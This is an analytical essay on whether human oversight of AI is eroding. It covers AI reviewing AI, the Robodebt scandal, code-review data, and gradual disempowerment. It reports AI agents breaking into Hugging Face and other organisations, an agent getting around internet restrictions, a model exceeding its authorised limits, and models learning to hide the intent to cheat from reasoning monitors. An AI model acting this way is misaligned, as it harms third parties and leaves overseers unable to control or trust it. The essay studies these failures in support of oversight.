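A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote an incorrect proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and this product is −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Lean accepted the resulting proof even though the written one was wrong.

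Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid motion, which the company announced in September. At one point the written paper gives a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. They say the Lean code doesn't show that the written proof is correct, but they don't say the proof is wrong.

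Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. That would support the theorem but complicate oversight, because people read the paper while the computer checks the code. A reader who sees a certificate next to a clear explanation may wrongly assume that the certificate covers the explanation.

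On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had also proved a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Outsiders can't check the claim because the company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

### Whether trusting AI reviewers is still oversight

The Riemann proof suggests that Bodkin and colleagues go too far in calling it "meaningless" to approve AI-written work without understanding it. The people who ran the checkers couldn't follow the 17 million lines of code, but their approval still gave everyone else a good reason to believe the theorem, because they had a precise statement that experts understood and a reliable way to test the code against it. Most software and research has neither, so the claim is more convincing there.

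People who run institutions have always approved things they didn't understand. A transport minister doesn't redo the calculations for a bridge, and a judge relies on a pathologist to say how somebody died. If an AI reviewer finds more errors than a human expert, refusing to use it would make the bridge less safe. Even comprehension audits let team members rely on one another's understanding.

However, the minister relies on more than one engineer's word. The engineers trained in different places, a rival firm would be happy to expose a mistake, and a negligent engineer could lose their licence. If the minister has doubts, somebody can explain the calculations. When AI systems write a piece of work and other AI systems review it, there may be nobody who can explain it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says staff must now have one copy of Astra read another's output.

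The reviewers might also miss the same errors, just as copies of an institution's stored goals could all contain the same error. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 0.1% of errors get past all three. But if half of the errors each reviewer misses come from a blind spot all three share, about 5% get past them.

There is some evidence that AI models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

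In Carro and colleagues' experiments, adding more AI judges to a panel did not significantly improve its accuracy. When all the judges were the same kind of model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true when the judges were different models. Using varied reviewers therefore seems worthwhile, but the study on correlated errors suggests that choosing models from different companies won't be enough.

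The programs that checked the Riemann proof are a better example of independence. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. These checkers also follow fixed logical rules, while the AI that found the proof relies on statistical patterns. Nobody has a comparable checker for whether an agency treats claimants fairly or whether an automated army is loyal.

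Delegated review can still count as oversight if the person in charge understands what the reviewers are looking for, can test and replace them, and has some evidence that they fail in different ways. An official at the benefits agency could give the AI reviewers a few hundred old claims that experienced caseworkers had settled, and see which mistakes every reviewer missed. The test would stop working once no caseworkers could settle a claim without AI.

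## How oversight holds up in systems already in use

The invented benefits agency has a real counterpart in Australia. Under a scheme now known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing.

### Robodebt

Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients have to report those earnings. Robodebt took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight.

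Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the rules cut the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$425 in each of 13 fortnights. It bills her A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

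Staff had previously investigated mismatches by hand and reached about 20,000 people a year. After the Department of Human Services launched an online platform in September 2016, it sent about 20,000 letters a week. People who disagreed had to find payslips, sometimes from as far back as 2010. The government expected to recover A$1.7 billion over five years, according to *Robodebt*, an account of the scheme by the Australian Greens, a political party.

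People could see the mistake without technical training. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not be lawful under the existing legislation. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* (2023) notes that many people recognised the flaws but did not challenge the system's output, and suggests that a dislike of uncertainty was one reason. In 2024 an inquiry found that a former head of the department had misrepresented legal advice and delayed telling the minister about the unlawful use of averaging.

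Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the Robodebt scheme at any time, but the people who could see from their payslips that it was wrong could only contest their own debts. A tribunal could cancel a debt, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the tribunal's first tier struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases. But those decisions were private and did not bind later cases, so the department could accept each loss and keep sending letters. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated in 2017 but could only make recommendations.

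The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator. The government then said it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. Later that month, in a test case brought by legal aid lawyers, it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

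The Conversation credits the remedy to community activism, journalism, political scrutiny and the legal aid system. All were outside the department, and they took almost three years from the first wave of criticism to stop the scheme.

Finding out what had gone wrong took longer still. A royal commission, which could compel people to give evidence, obtained over 958,000 documents and reported in July 2023. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission concluded that the original automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm". It recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services and a body to audit them.

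UTS (2023) reports that the government accepted both proposals, but an April opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) said that nothing had changed. It described newer automated assessments in which a reviewer can only order the system to decide again. The legal scholar Terry Carney, however, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural reasons for such failures.

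Robodebt relied on division by 26 and involved no AI. Its critics could explain the error to a journalist or a judge in a sentence, but correcting it still took years. If the department had used a model that nobody could explain, the lawyers would have found it much harder to prove that the debts were wrong. But better understanding inside the department might have changed little, because the people who could stop the scheme already had legal advice against it.

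### Who reads the code

The numbers for software are much better, because programmers usually record who checked each change. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague may comment on particular lines before somebody merges it (accepts it into the shared code).

Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed the comprehension audits, examined these records for the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before programmers had AI agents that could write whole changes, with the nine months to June 2026. By then at least 17% of the proposed changes showed traces of AI, and the true share is probably higher because many tools leave no trace. The typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as before.

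The table leaves out 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. Its last two rows come from dividing the study's published totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that another person reviewed | 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines in a reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
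| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

People were still reviewing nearly four-fifths of ordinary changes. Comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate for changes without detected AI, and to 36% for changes with it. But much of that drop happened because changes got longer. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, and by the same amount with or without detected AI.

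Which measure matters depends on what the extra lines were. If they were new logic, reviewers were giving each piece far less attention. If they were automatically generated files, which the study counted like any others, reviewers may have been right to skip them.

Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing to say, or discuss it with the programmer in person. Another can leave five remarks about spelling and miss a security hole. The study also didn't count the summaries that reviewers write at the end. Bodkin and colleagues say that a decline in comments doesn't prove that people understand less, and that people might not understand enough even if the rate held steady.

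Human review declined more clearly among the accounts that submit huge numbers of changes. People reviewed about 49% of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes roughly tripled, to about 15%. Over the same period, the share of all merged changes that a person reviewed fell from 76% to 68%, but only from 78% to 77% when these accounts are excluded. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from a few dozen accounts, though Bodkin and colleagues did not establish how many of them used AI.

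Much of it also came from newer or less active projects. In projects with at least five changes in every quarter studied, people still reviewed 44% of the high-volume accounts' changes in June 2026, compared with about 13% in the rest. When a project starts out with automated contributors, the people on it may never develop the habit of reading those contributors' work.

Other studies of open-source software seem to disagree about how closely people check AI's work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. Developers with no established responsibility for the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human changes, but all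 five agents' changes were merged faster.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A long change can get more comments than a short one but fewer per line. An average can also be high because reviewers argued at length over a few changes and ignored the rest.

### A company that doubled its output

None of the open-source figures show whether less review led to worse software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from inside a company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged changes per engineer. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

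| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Proposed changes that were merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's volume of changes grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved without comment roughly twice as many as before.

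If the starting percentages applied to the earlier volume, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, so they were doing more work in total. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The changes that people did examine also took longer. Before volumes rose, the slowest tenth of changes with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by having work bypass its human reviewers, because they had not become any faster.

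Code quality did not visibly collapse, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly. Programmers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same margin. This suggests they were doing more work overall, rather than fixing the AI's mistakes.

This is reassuring about faults that show up quickly. But somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, so a company whose staff looked less carefully could have more faults without more reverts. The merge rate has a similar weakness, because changes pass more easily when approval becomes automatic. He and colleagues say that their measures miss incidents, hidden defects and hard-to-maintain code, and can rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

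The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI because it had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the comparison was not randomized, unlike the earlier experiments on programmers.

### What the AI companies report about themselves

The companies that build the most advanced models have gone further, but outsiders know about this almost entirely from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (2026) that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% six months earlier. Bodkin and colleagues add that, by Anthropic's count, AI is at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

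"Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. By this definition, somebody oversees all the work, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person could do so without understanding the result.

OpenAI has published data on how often its staff intervene in its agents' work. They intervened in more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

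A later fall in that figure would be hard to interpret. If people intervene in 50% of tasks this year and 20% next year, the agents may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking the agents' work. OpenAI could find out which by planting errors in some of that work and recording how many its staff caught. Neither company has said what level of any of these measures would make it slow down.

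Statements by staff at AI companies suggest that some have mostly stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Someone at Anthropic described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been working on. These are individual remarks, and people who feel this way may be more likely to say so.

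Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, presents much the same change as progress. He says Anthropic has reached a stage where automatic reviews check the agents' work and people deal with exceptions. In the next stage he describes, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and other AI systems start most of them.

### How long people took to notice

Managing by exception works only if someone notices the exceptions. Several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long this takes.

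Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. In another case, an agent gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June, but people learned of it only in August.

Anthropic also found that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests.

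| Incident in 2026 | What happened next | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 3 to 5 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 11–13 July | OpenAI attributed it to its agents on 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Medicare portal access, 18 June | People learned of it in August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's security tests, from April | Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

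The last row measures the time until the public heard, so Anthropic may have known much sooner. The table also includes only incidents that somebody eventually discovered. If others have gone unnoticed, the average delay is longer than the table shows.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack four days before the company running the agents recognised them as its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explained in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) why the attack was hard to follow. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Reading all the messages and files at 30 seconds each would take 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks.

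Both companies stopped some of their work once they knew what had happened. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and within five days said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the wider pause to this incident, while the Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during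 the summer.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company found this problem before any customer had the model.

These decisions delayed the companies in a very competitive business, so they are good evidence that people there could still stop a system and were sometimes willing to. They are weaker evidence that stopping prevents harm. OpenAI worked out who was behind the attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended, and the September episode happened after the company had paused once and tightened its controls.

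### Reading the model's reasoning

One way to notice sooner would be to look at what an agent is planning. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language as they work, so a person or another AI system can read it and raise an alarm before the agent acts. METR's investigators examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour, and thought the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test was scored.

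OpenAI has said its newest model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than before. If this continues, overseers could lose one of the few sources of information about an agent's aims that they can read without special tools.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which the reasoning an AI system gave did not reflect what had driven its actions. Training can make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read the reasoning of another that was learning to program. The monitor caught more cheating when it could see the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the model being trained for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it often learned to cheat without writing the intention down.

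A company that relies on its models' written reasoning therefore has to avoid training them to make that reasoning look good. It also needs a check that doesn't depend on the reasoning, such as a record of which outside systems an agent has contacted.

### Erosion or a change of method

Mitchell and colleagues would see the code-review figures as evidence of the erosion of oversight they warn about. The number of changes that nobody reviewed at He and colleagues' company fits this view, as do statements by researchers who no longer read code.

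A defender of the companies could reply that reading everything was never the aim. Factories test samples of what they make, and banks limit how much a clerk can pay out without a second signature. On this view, AI developers are adopting the same methods, and the pauses of 2026 show that people remain in charge. Similarly, He and colleagues recommend that software firms decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

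The records clearly show that people are reading a smaller share of the work. It is much less certain whether sampling, limits and pauses make up for this, and each has different weaknesses.

If a reviewer checks a random 0.5% of an agent's actions, about 200 faulty actions will occur, on average, by the time the reviewer examines one, however common the fault is. That may be acceptable for clumsy code, but it is far too many for break-ins, so a company has to prevent those by limiting what an agent can reach. Such limits failed at OpenAI in both July and September. Pauses can stop a problem from happening again, but they come too late for the first victim, and the damage by then depends on how much the agents can do before anyone notices. If agents work three times as fast and people take just as long to notice, three times as much can go wrong.

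Oversight seems to be changing form before anyone has shown that the new form works. The companies could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing how many errors their sampling catches, how often agents exceed their limits, and how long staff take to notice.

Even good evidence from samples is useless if nobody has to act on it. Australia had such evidence years before Robodebt ended. Each tribunal decision that rejected income averaging examined one debt out of a very large number and found the same fault. The department treated each fault as an error in one person's case and kept averaging everyone else's income.

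## Whether losing oversight could make a social order permanent

Robodebt ended because journalists, lawyers and campaigners outside the department could still put pressure on the government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions respond to people partly because they need them, and that AI could slowly remove that need. Unlike a ruler's deliberate entrenchment, this would not require a plan, because companies, officials and voters would each make choices that looked sensible at the time.

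People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike, boycott or sue. They also have influence because institutions need them to function. A government that depends on income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

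### How much of the chain has evidence

| Step in the argument | What supports it | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need their labour, taxes, consent and soldiers | The history of taxation, schooling and war | How much of the good treatment depends on the need |
| AI reduces the need | A few cases, such as Chinese agencies that bought facial recognition and later hired fewer police | That this will extend to most work |
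| Institutions that need people less serve them less | Countries that live on oil revenue | That income from AI would have the same effect |
| People who lose influence in one area find it harder to defend elsewhere | Cases of lobbying and propaganda | That the losses would spread faster than people could correct them |
| People can never regain their influence | No direct evidence | The whole step |

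In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. These figures show how much the economy depends on people, but not whether this dependence leads to people being treated well. Kulveit and colleagues rely for that claim on historical research showing that governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers often built schools and extended political rights.

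However, being needed seems to give people power mainly when they can refuse. The tsars needed their serfs as farm workers and soldiers but kept them bound, and the labour shortage after the Black Death did not protect peasants in parts of eastern Europe.

Political scientists call a country that lives mostly on income such as oil revenue a rentier state. Its government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing ordinary people, who then take less part in politics. Norway isn't a clear counterexample, even though it has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, because it was a democracy before it found the oil and it still taxes its workers heavily. Its history suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives influence how the money affects its politics.

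The need for people could also fall because everyone expects it to. If students think AI will soon do all translation, fewer of them will train as translators, and firms will have to use AI sooner.

The fourth step, the most original part of the argument, is that protecting people from the effects of AI can give the state more power over them. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everybody an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on the state for money, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people have protected their economic position by relying more on a government that has less reason to listen to them. Likewise, a state that protects citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read.

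Reforms can spread through the same connections between institutions. British campaigners against the slave trade changed public opinion, then the law, and then a very profitable industry. Kulveit and colleagues have no data on whether AI would make harm spread more easily than corrections.

Giving work to machines does not by itself make a social order permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who argues that the order would be permanent has to explain how people would lose all three.

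### When people and models learn from each other

People might keep the power to change a social order but stop wanting to. Language models learn from what people write and influence people's opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

Suppose 100 people want to estimate how many benefit claims an agency wrongly refuses. In each round, everyone makes a new observation that is imprecise but unbiased. They tell an AI what they believe, and it sends back a combined estimate. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it includes what they said earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice, become too confident, and report their overconfident beliefs back to the AI.

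Let *N* be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight it gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's belief. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group never settles on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and always does so eventually if the product is 1 or less. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. At a product of 1.1, the weight of the recycled beliefs grows by about 5% a round, or roughly 14,000-fold in 200 rounds. The evidence from new observations grows only 200-fold, so the errors of the first few rounds win.

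This threshold is less alarming when we consider that an AI with millions of users would probably give each of them very little weight. If its weights for all its users add up to 1, the number of users cancels out, and the group goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The model also assumes that people never compare their beliefs with each other and never trust the AI less after it has misled them. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking could pull people away from a false belief.

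They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics were four contested opinions from Reddit. All four groups ended up close to one extreme, including one that had started out divided between two camps. But the simulated people were told how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence, so the result shows that the loop can work in ordinary language but doesn't show that real people would behave this way.

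The real-world evidence comes from a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. But over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures indicated a loss after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

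Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Users' questions to a chatbot are also a poor measure of their beliefs, because users may instead have learned which questions it answers well.

### Assistants that hold on to the past

A personal AI assistant could slow changes in people's values without ever telling them anything false. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate 1,000 people who each have an AI assistant. Conditions in their society keep changing, and so do the values that suit them. Experience moves people towards the new values, and the influence of neighbours makes their values more alike. Each assistant pulls its user back towards its model of the user's past values.

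Without neighbours, a person's values trail behind steadily changing conditions by

(1/w) × (1 + α/λ) steps

where *w* is how fast the person learns from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's influence, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture. The table applies the model's equations with its default values of 0.05 for *w* and 0.1 for λ. The last column assumes that institutions follow public opinion as fast as people learn from experience.

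| Assistant's influence (α) | Delay behind steady change | Time for the remaining gap to halve after a sudden change | Speed of social change, as a share of the outside pressure for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 steps | 14 steps | 1/2 |
| 0.1 (default) | 40 steps | 32 steps | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 89 steps | 1/7 |

Tomašev and colleagues call the effect in the last column double stagnation. People cling to old values, so institutions change more slowly, which gives people less reason to change their values.

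They describe the danger as value lock-in, but the equations mostly produce delay. In the third column, people always catch up eventually. In the fourth, society keeps moving unless the assistants never update their picture of anyone. Delay can still do great harm, because a reform that comes 100 years late does not help the people who needed it.

Much of the result also follows from the model's assumptions. The assistant can only pull people backwards, so more influence necessarily makes things worse. An assistant that introduced its user to new arguments might do the opposite. In the model, values count as good when they fit the surrounding society. In the country of the twelve families, those values might be deference and obedience, and a farmer who still believed in equality would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society can be morally necessary.

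One proposal is to weaken the assistant's influence whenever its user falls out of step with current conditions. Someone would have to decide what counts as out of step, and a ruling group would very much want to make that decision.

### A welfare state that nobody can explain

A hypothetical country replaces its tax and benefit rules with an AI system that sets every household's payments each month. Parliament tells the system to raise a certain amount of revenue and keep poverty below 5%, and it does both. But it has learned that families who frequently move are slow to repay overpayments, so it pays them less, and poor families move the most. It also taxes family trusts lightly because it predicts that their owners would otherwise take the money abroad. Nobody chose these patterns, and no official can explain them.

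| | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could notice? | Caseworkers who remember the old rules | Researchers with access to payment records | Researchers using AI, if they still have access |
| Who could prove it? | An official who applies the old rules to the same households | Outsiders who can test the system | The same outsiders, if the law still lets them |
| Who could change it? | Parliament | Parliament, with the supplier's help | Parliament, if anyone can build a replacement |
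| What would switching off cost? | A few weeks of overtime | Months of late payments | Up to two years of late payments |

A woman who receives a smaller payment than her neighbour can't tell whether the reason is her last three addresses or one of a hundred other differences between them. In the system's first year, a caseworker could recognise the problem by comparing her payment with what the old rules would have given her. Thirty years later, few people remember being paid under any other system, and the injustice can be seen only by comparing thousands of households.

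To prove that the software gives households less because they move often, outsiders could simply enter pairs of invented households that are identical except for how often they have moved. If the frequent movers receive less in nearly every pair, moving is the cause, even if nobody knows how the software uses the information. A judge could understand this test without understanding the software. But the testers would need access to the software, and they would have to think of testing for moves.

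Parliament could then ban the use of past addresses. But the system might still infer who moves often from the number of schools their children have attended, so the testers would have to repeat their tests after every change.

How disruptive it would be to switch off the system depends on how many people can still do its work by hand. Suppose 3 million households receive payments and a caseworker can settle 640 claims a month. Without the system, the country would need about 4,700 caseworkers to settle every household's claim each month. If it had 6,000 caseworkers in the first year but only 200 after thirty years, those 200 would need about 23 months to reach every household once.

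With a prepared fallback, the government could instead keep paying every household what it received last month, and have the 200 caseworkers deal only with births, job losses and other changes. If 3% of households have such a change each month, that makes 90,000 claims, and the caseworkers can handle 128,000. They could use the spare time to reassess every household over six to seven years. The old injustice would continue for many people until they were reassessed, but nobody would starve while parliament fixed it. This assumes that the caseworkers still know how to do the work and have written rules to apply.

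### Unable to stop it, or afraid to

The welfare system's stop button still works after thirty years, but the minister doesn't dare to press it. If people really couldn't stop a system, its button would do nothing, perhaps because copies were running on computers outside the government's control, or because an automated army was protecting them.

Being unable to stop a system and being afraid to stop it could look the same for decades, but they call for different remedies. People who can't stop a system need technical access to it, or help from somebody stronger. If they only fear the consequences, they can reduce the harm from stopping it. For example, the government could switch the system off in one-twentieth of the country, where 200 caseworkers could settle every claim in about five weeks. A breakdown might also help, because the country would already have suffered the late payments,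 and parliament might decide not to restore the system.

Fear of switching off can last a long time because doing so would harm some people and benefit others. The minister would take the blame for late payments next week, while the benefits of a fairer system might arrive after the next election. Families with lightly taxed trusts would also have a strong reason to emphasise the danger.

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that this kind of dependence becomes irreversible. Governments keep moving their experts from long-term work to the latest crisis, the experts leave, and rebuilding their departments always looks less urgent than something else. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards such as a register for contesting decisions. These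 estimates are conjecture because they come from equations, not from observing any government.

Governments already pay for fire engines and reserve soldiers that are idle most of the time, so the claim that sensible institutions will never pay to rebuild their capacity is also too strong. Sahoo's own remedies are similar in that they protect budgets for long-term work and require people to make some decisions themselves, even though this is slower. In the welfare state, that would mean keeping several thousand caseworkers practised in their work.

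### Why correction might survive

Voters can vote out a government that made them poorer without understanding the tax code. Courts can also act without technical knowledge. For example, they can rule that an agency must cancel any refusal it can't justify, which would force the agency to explain its system, replace it or lose every case. Shareholders can own a company without knowing how its machines work.

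Kulveit and colleagues reply that these institutions could survive in form while politicians relied on AI to draft laws, interpret them and recommend what to do next. Property might not protect people much either. They cite the English landed aristocracy, who kept their estates but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects shares in an AI company to guarantee their influence, but it is also a case of rapid growth weakening an old hierarchy, so it gives little support to the idea that a hierarchy could become permanent.

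Failures and competition can force governments to revise a system, but they mostly correct faults that make an institution weaker. If the welfare system stopped collecting revenue, the government would notice within a month. But underpaying families who frequently move saves money, and a rival country would gain nothing by pointing it out. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to disadvantage countries that keep people involved at the expense of growth.

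In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that arguments that losing oversight could make a social order permanent cover how one loss of influence leads to another, but few of the ways people fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and unions in creative industries have already gone on strike over it. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.

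This is a good criticism of any account in which people simply watch their influence disappear. But resistance has to succeed, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Differences between countries may matter more, because a country that kept its caseworkers could give people elsewhere something to compare their own system with, as richer countries did for Soviet citizens.

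In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, with people remaining in charge. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice a problem, but the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on rapid progress. The disagreement is mainly about whether people would use the time. They could start with the measurements Kulveit and colleagues propose, which track how complex legislation has become and what share of major company decisions AI makes.

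AI could also make governments easier to scrutinise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for collective decision-making before they are urgently needed. In the welfare state, a claimants' association could use AI to run the paired tests every month on thousands of household types, which no group of volunteers could do by hand. This would help only if the association could choose its own AI and the law gave it access to the government's system.

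### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A hierarchy can last without anyone losing the ability to understand it. Serfdom lasted in Russia even though everybody there understood it. A railway gauge is also easy to understand, since it is only the distance between two rails, but changing it is extremely expensive once a country has built its tracks and trains to fit. The twelve families could likewise keep their ranks with machines they understood perfectly.

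Losing comprehension isn't enough to make an order permanent either, because people can test, replace or switch off something they can't explain. It mostly slows correction. Suppose that in any year there is a 30% chance that somebody notices the injustice in the welfare system, a 20% chance that they can then prove it, a 20% chance that the proof persuades parliament, and a 50% chance that parliament accepts the cost of change. The yearly chance of correction would be 0.6%, and half of such injustices would last more than 115 years. If officials understood the system, the first two chances might rise to 60% and 80%, and half would be corrected within about 14 years.

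All of these numbers are invented, but they illustrate the size of the remaining gap. For a social order to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of correction would have to be more than 8,000 times smaller than 0.6%. Loss of comprehension could help reduce that chance, but other conditions, such as an army that never refuses orders and the absence of any rival, would have to keep it tiny for the whole period.

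If nobody understands the system, even the families at the top, with their trusts, can't be sure it will keep taxing them lightly. An update might end their advantage, and they wouldn't know how to restore it. The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* for extreme stability requires an institution that can detect and correct changes in its own machines. A particular hierarchy is therefore most secure when its rulers, or AI systems loyal to them, understand the system and nobody else does.

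Machines might also maintain an order that no human understood. People could then lose their influence permanently, but the old ruling families would probably lose theirs too.
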